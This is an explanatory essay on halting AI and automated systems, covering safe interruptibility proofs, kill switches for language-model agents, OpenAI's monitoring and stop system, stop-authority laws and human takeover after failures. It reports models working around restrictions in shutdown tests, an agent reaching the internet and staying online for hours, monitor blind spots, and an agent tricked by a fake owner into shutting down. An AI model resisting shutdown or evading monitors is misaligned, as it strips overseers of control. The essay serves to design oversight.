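(The full versions also update these values gradually and give less weight to later rewards.)

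In the example, entering the busy market earns nothing by itself. The program then either trades, which earns £10, or leaves, which earns nothing. Q-learning values entering at £10 because it uses the value of the best next action, trading, even when the supervisor made the program leave. Sarsa includes the forced exits, so it values entering at only £5, and the program switches to the quiet market. The remedy is to update Sarsa with the action the program would have chosen itself, which brings the value back to £10.

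The learner still needs enough chances to try each action. If the supervisor pulled it out of the busy market every time, it would never discover that a trade there earns £10. The proof also covers only the behaviour the learner eventually settles on, so interruptions can still affect what it does before then. Because a safely interruptible program doesn't learn from its halts, it will keep returning to the busy market, and the supervisor will have to keep watching it.

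The magnet effect in share trading, where traders rush to sell before a halt, is a human version of the same problem. A program that ignored past halts wouldn't join the rush, but it would sometimes be stuck with shares that its rivals had already sold. Its owner would therefore have a reason to train it to take past halts into account.

### When the other agents are interrupted

When several learning programs interact, halting one can change how another behaves, even if the other is never halted itself. Suppose program B earns £8 a round by selling to program A, but only £2 when A's supervisor has halted A. B could earn £6 a round in another market. If A is halted half the time, B's average falls to £5, so B moves to the other market.

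*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies two kinds of learner in this situation. Joint action learners can see what every agent does, so B would record its £8 and £2 rounds separately. For these learners, the paper gives realistic conditions on the learning method that make interruption safe. Independent learners see only their own actions and rewards, and the same conditions aren't enough for them. But if they can detect interruptions, they can discard the experience gathered while others were interrupted. B would then learn only from the £8 rounds and stay in the market.

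Discarding every round in which any agent was interrupted wastes much of the learners' experience when there are many agents. If 100 agents are each interrupted in a random 1 percent of rounds, only about 37 percent of rounds are usable. At 5 percent each, fewer than one round in a hundred is usable. With a shared breaker that halted everyone together in 1 percent of rounds, the learners would lose only that 1 percent, which is a small point in its favour. Agents owned by different firms would also have to tell one another when they had been halted, and a firm may not want its rivals to know that its system has gone wrong.

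### Agents built on language models

Companies use reinforcement learning to train language models too, so keeping halts from affecting the rewards is a sensible precaution. But these results don't guarantee that it will work for such models. The proof for Q-learning relies on trying every action in every situation many times, which is impossible when a situation can be any text. A language model can also take halts into account without ever having been halted, because its training data describes off switches and its instructions may mention one.

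Recent models have sometimes worked around restrictions, including in tests of whether they would allow a shutdown. Perez cautions that these tests use stylised dilemmas, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty for disobeying a stop command can make disobedience always unacceptable to an AI system. If the penalty is a million points, the system still gains by disobeying when a task is worth two million. The designer has to rank the stop command above every other goal, which works only if the surrounding systems can cope with the sudden halt.

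Perez therefore recommends putting the stop outside the model. A language model produces only text, and a separate program turns that text into an email, a payment or a trade. That program is conventional software, so its operator can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that targets the resources agents need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such controls work only if the agent cannot change them.

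Agents can also stop too readily. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. In a market, a firm could use fake stop orders to shut down its competitors' agents, so a halt mechanism has to check who is giving the order.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

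In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system that tracks and can stop the jobs its models run for research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

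凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the stop works. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or automatically pauses the job, so the system can act as both a circuit breaker and a kill switch. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stored permissions take time to expire or update, which can delay the stop by up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

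Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs but not the company's public services, which have separate arrangements. If it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. That is a reasonable safe state for research, where a halted experiment can usually wait. It would be much riskier for an AI system that screens a bank's payments, because a fault in the stop mechanism could hold up every payment.

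The table compares the 35 seconds with events described earlier and with one of OpenAI's own halts.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A relay clears a fault on a power line | Under 0.1 seconds |
| CME's pause during the 2010 flash crash | 5 seconds |
| The 2025 Iberian collapse, from the first large loss in the table above to the last link with France tripping | 26 seconds |
| Control Room stops a job's output after an order | Up to 35 seconds |
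| The second group of Virginia data centres leaves the grid in 2026 | 67 seconds after the first |
| OpenAI staff end a training run by hand in September 2026 | About 2.5 hours after the alert |

If the output takes 35 seconds to stop, a loop that repeats every millisecond could complete 35,000 rounds in that time. In a loop that repeats once a second, a disturbance that grows 1 percent each round would grow by only about 42 percent, so this kind of stop could work well for slower loops. But a program selling at the pace of the large one in the 2010 flash crash could sell about 1,500 contracts in 35 seconds, more than all the remaining bids at the lowest point could have absorbed.

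The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timing of a halt on 20 September. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first reached the internet, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and the agent was online for more than two and a half hours. If staff had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and it had taken effect within 35 seconds, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes.

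Detection may be the weaker part of a circuit breaker. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks, running the monitor ten times on each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. If each run had an independent 50 percent chance of catching each attack, the monitor would have caught about 999 in 1,000 attacks at least once. It evidently had consistent blind spots, which neither repeating the checks nor stopping the system faster would fix.

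### Who may give the order

Perez argues that stopping a machine is a legal and institutional problem as well as a technical one. The law has to establish what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Rules for older machines differ on these points. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. At California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one.

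Giving more people the power to stop a system reduces missed emergencies but increases false stops. Suppose three people each respond independently to half of all emergencies, and each orders one false stop a year. If any of them can act alone, they miss one emergency in eight and cause three false stops a year. If all three have to agree, false stops almost disappear, but they miss seven emergencies in eight.

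People also need to know that they have the power to stop a system. After the death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone used the emergency stop within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but it costs little to remind people.

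With AI agents, the person who sees the danger, the person who can stop the system and the person with the legal right to stop it may work for different companies. Perez used two language models to classify recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of 1,213 cases. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases such as fraud and biased risk scores, and mostly technical ability in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. The 80 percent figure probably makes successful stops look rarer than they are, because a system stopped before it does harm is unlikely to appear in a database of harms.

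Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop an AI agent at every point where stopping it is possible, and emergency public powers over infrastructure such as data centres. Regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need to decide. Other measures would prepare for failed stops by providing backup channels and ways to contain and repair the damage.

Existing laws and bills give the power to very different people, as Perez and Stan describe.

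| Law or bill | Who could order a stop |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for a high-risk system in use | People assigned by the company using it |
| South Korea's informatisation law | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam's AI law | State agencies, while developers and providers must act themselves after a serious incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026 | The Homeland Security secretary |
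| AI Emergency Button Act, a US bill from September 2026 | The AI companies |

Who may order a shutdown matters because companies have a commercial reason to keep a system running, and a government may act on evidence that it doesn't disclose. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access to the public model returned only on 1 July. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

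A model supplier could also act as a shared operator for its customers' agents. Suppose many traders react in parallel with a total loop gain of 1.05, and one supplier's agents account for a third of it. Stopping those agents would lower the gain to 0.7 and end the loop. It might also cut off hospitals and shops that use the same model, and exchanges and financial regulators might have no say in the decision.

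### The European oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider must build this in and explain it in the instructions, and the organisation using the system must assign people to oversee it. That organisation must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

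Perez mainly criticises the Act for requiring a stop button without specifying when someone must press it, on what evidence, or who is responsible if the stop fails or comes too late. No public authority can press the button. National regulators can order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but they can give the operator up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

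These powers suit a product that has turned out to be unsafe, but they are far too slow for an escalating loop. Each high-risk system has its own stop button, so nobody gets the power to halt several companies' systems together. Trading firms' kill functions and the Pentagon's rules on deactivating weapons don't give anyone that power either.

### Britain's argument over a kill switch

In Britain, people worried about quite different dangers have called for an AI kill switch. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for one ahead of regulation in September 2026. Popowicz, who reported his call, also reported a warning from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that technology was increasing risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined.

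A month earlier, Bailey had written that countries needed to strengthen cybersecurity and do more to correct vulnerabilities, according to *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026). He was then more concerned about AI that could help attackers break into banks than about trading programs reacting to one another. A switch that disables a dangerous model might help against such an attack. If trading programs enter a runaway loop, though, each may be working as its owner intended, and the operator would need to stop the trading between them.

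The proposals in Parliament are broader still. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a change to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. The campaign group worked on the amendment with Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones has proposed similar powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

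MLex's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the UK government won't support a proposed law against developing superintelligent AI, but hasn't ruled out narrower measures on national security. An emergency power over data centres might qualify, since its supporters defend it on those grounds.

A ministerial power to shut down data centres would be a poor tool against loops between machines. A British minister couldn't shut down agents running in data centres abroad, and Stan notes that large models run across many sites so that they can survive the loss of any one. Shutting down a data centre would also stop every other service in the building. If many large data centres shut down at once, the grid would suddenly lose their demand, as it did in Virginia, so the grid operator would need to control the sequence and pace of the shutdown.

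## Can people take over in time?

After a stop, somebody has to work out what went wrong and decide whether to restart the system, repair it or run it by hand. Drivers of automated cars can take back the controls in two or three seconds, but they need several times as long to understand the traffic around them. In three accidents that official investigators examined, people had between four minutes and about an hour to act, but they failed mostly because they didn't know what was wrong.

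### Why watching is poor preparation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the basic problem in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate, so the operator gets the hardest cases with less practice than before.

Operators' skills fade without use, especially their sense of when to act and how strongly. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only monitored the process for years may have become inexperienced again, and could cause these swings in a plant that is already in trouble.

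Operators' awareness of the process fades too. A person running a process keeps track of its current state and where it is heading, and this understanding takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which an operator who has to take over suddenly cannot do.

According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it can't any more.

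Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the loss of awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and then made it fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, probably because they had shifted from working with information to passively receiving it. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

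The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to office workers who monitor AI agents and step in when something goes wrong. The comparison is plausible, but an agent's supervisor may have to reconstruct hours of messages and tool calls, which is a different task from reading a plant's instruments.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

The best measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a warning or hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

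Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, so experiments with repeated trials underestimate how long people would take in a first emergency. Drivers also took over faster when the situation was urgent, which suggests that some slower drivers were choosing to look around first.

These figures measure how soon people act, which can be before they understand the situation. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each scene, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speed was still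 improving at 20 seconds.

The table lists these results alongside others that Lu and colleagues cite. The rows come from different experiments, so they don't describe a single driver.

| Step | Time after the warning, or viewing time |
|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 seconds |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.5 seconds |
| First intervention | 2.7 seconds |
| Driver knows where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds |
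| Driver spots a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as someone who never gave up control | At least 8 seconds |
| Driver can judge the other cars' relative speeds | 20 seconds or more |
| Steering and speed are fully stable again | Up to 20 or 40 seconds |

The pedestrian result comes from *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel et al., 2016), a simulator study that compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds.

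Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and proposed a simple rule for how much warning a car should give:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to act, and the recommended warning left another 6 seconds after that. More than two-thirds of the warning time was therefore for what happens after the driver takes the controls.

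Some people also take much longer than average. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over from an automated car. Liang and colleagues list one group of older drivers who had been reading and took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution (a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses), about one in twelve would need more than seven seconds and about one in a hundred more than ten. EE World reports that drivers in a study by Eriksson and Stanton took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

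Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as the warning time grows beyond the time drivers need to take over, but get worse if the warning comes unnecessarily early, partly because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a crash can't hurt anyone. Four car makers reported 1,143 takeovers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. The difference matters little for exchanges or AI agents, because neither figure includes the time it takes to diagnose a complicated fault. Lu and colleagues' participants had to understand at most six other cars. For someone taking over a market or a network of agents, the 15 to 30 minutes that plant operators allowed themselves is probably a better guide, although that was a custom and nobody had measured whether it was enough.

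### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes how a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On that server, a setting meant to activate the new code instead activated the old program, which no longer recognised when it had filled an order.

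The software generated about four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error with the old program. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

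Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as trading began, so the delay came after they had spotted the problem. The account holding the unwanted shares also collected positions from other sources, which made it hard to tell where the unwanted shares were coming from. The monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the fault while the system was still connected to the market.

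In one attempted fix, the team made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the old program to start on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a software fault, but here it was safe only if the team knew which server was faulty.

The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the loss grew at a steady rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved about $400 million, even if nobody had found the cause. An automatic limit would have been far quicker. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to any control over orders. At that morning's average pace, the software would have exceeded the limit in about a second.

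### Air France 447, 2009

Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, a co-pilot took the controls almost at once. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

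| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns from his rest break |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot at the controls had raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed until it stalled. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The crew never identified the stall. The BEA thinks it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain came back.

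The pilots got little help during the handover. The aircraft's computers had detected the inconsistent speed readings, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and not the cause. The messages also replaced one another quickly, and reading them took attention away from flying.

The stall warning was misleading as well. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected the readings, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose again. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false.

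Practice might have helped the co-pilots. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The autopilot normally did the flying there, and it disconnected when the instruments were least reliable, leaving them to fly by hand.

### The silent control room, 2003

The operators in Ohio had much more time than the pilots before the North American power failure of August 2003 began to spread by itself. The alarm system at the utility FirstEnergy failed at about 2:14 p.m., and the first major line touched a tree and disconnected at 3:05:41 p.m., according to BTW Media. The loss of another line an hour later set off the uncontrolled cascade.

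FirstEnergy's operators didn't use the time they had before the 2003 blackout because they thought nothing was wrong. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that more than 90 minutes passed after the last alarm before they began to suspect that the alarm system had failed. By then they had missed the loss of three high-voltage lines. Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that the investigators later concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider failure by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area.

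To FirstEnergy's operators, a failed alarm system looked the same as a quiet afternoon. The company had no procedure to keep them continually aware of whether their monitoring tools were working, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had asked who would notice a failed alarm, and suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary. In a simple version, the alarm system sends a test signal every minute, and a separate device sounds if two signals in a row fail to arrive. This would have alerted the operators before 2:20 p.m., about 45 minutes before they lost the first of those lines.

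### What Petrov's decision doesn't prove

Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the false missile warning of 1983. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) puts the time he had at 30 minutes. He understood the warning system's limits well enough to suspect a malfunction and had time to consider it, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute.

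Petrov's case shows that a person can correct a machine when there is time and reason for doubt, but not how often people will do so. Suppose real attacks come once a century, and a warning system detects all of them but also gives a false warning once a decade. Only one warning in eleven would then be real. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would be right ten times out of eleven, and until the first real attack would seem to have judged as well as Petrov did.

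His task was also easier than most handovers in one respect, because he had to judge a warning and, if he was right, the safe course was to do nothing. The Air France pilots had to fly an aircraft while they worked out what was wrong with it.

### What a handover needs

People can take over only if the halted system stays safe long enough for them to understand the problem. Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly the process can fail. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. People can manage the shutdown if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. This is a strong argument for keeping some decisions away from machines altogether.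 It depends on how long a safe state lasts, so it holds even if people have no better judgement than machines.

The person taking over also needs a short explanation. Air France's crew saw a list of consequences, and Knight's staff had 97 emails they didn't read. In the parcel marketplace described earlier, the system could send one message explaining that bookings stopped because requests had reached eight times their usual number, and that the rise began when a courier changed its price ten minutes before. The message could also confirm that medical orders are still going through and give the time when the pause will start to delay other deliveries. If the cause is unknown, the message should make that clear, because a confident wrong guess could lead to a repair like Knight's.

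Staff need practice at taking over, but they get the least with the most reliable systems. Bainbridge observed that automation which rarely needs help may require the greatest investment in training. Simulators can teach quick responses to known faults, but nobody can rehearse an unknown one, so training also has to cover general methods of diagnosis. But Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that training and procedures, like automation, can increase the problem they are meant to reduce. The BEA lists procedures that are too numerous or too detailed among the reasons pilots may be unprepared for surprises.

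One named person should have the authority to keep the system stopped. On flight 447, one co-pilot took over the controls without announcing it, and the other took them back almost immediately, also unannounced. Knight's technology staff had no clear rule for disconnecting the system. A deputy should take over automatically if the named person doesn't respond within a set time, because that person may be asleep.

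The restart should happen in stages. An exchange can reopen with an auction. A marketplace of agents could also readmit a quarter of its members first and measure how they react to one another. Suppose their loop gain is 0.3. If members react in parallel and the first quarter is typical, readmitting everyone would raise the gain to about 1.2 and restart the loop. Staff would learn this while disturbances were still dying out, and could change the pricing rule before letting more members in. Otherwise, they would have to readmit fewer than 83 percent of members to keep the gain under 1.

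### How long should a pause be?

The pause has to be long enough for the slow cases. Suppose staff take a median of ten minutes to diagnose a fault, and their times follow a log-normal distribution in which one standard deviation means taking twice or half as long. A ten-minute pause would then be too short half the time. It would have to last 31 minutes to be long enough in 95 percent of cases, and 50 minutes for 99 percent. Few stock exchanges would accept such a long halt after every sharp price move, and a longer halt gives traders more reason to sell before it begins.

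An experiment could replace these invented numbers. Trained staff would supervise a simulated market of AI agents for full working shifts, with a breaker that rarely trips. Researchers would randomly assign pauses of 1, 5, 15 or 30 minutes and give half the staff a short explanation of why the breaker tripped. Some trips would be false, and others would follow a real loop. In a few sessions, the alarm would fail.

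The experiment should mainly measure whether people identify the cause and restart the market without setting off the loop again. How soon they act matters much less, since Knight Capital's staff acted and made the fault worse. If a short explanation let people do as well in 5 minutes as others did in 30, improving the message would be much cheaper than lengthening the halt.

Each person's first trip would be the most informative, because people get faster with practice and start to expect the next one. But using only first trips, researchers would need about 200 people for each pause length, or 800 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct restarts from 80 to 90 percent. They could then bring the same people back after six months without practice to find out how often staff need to rehearse.
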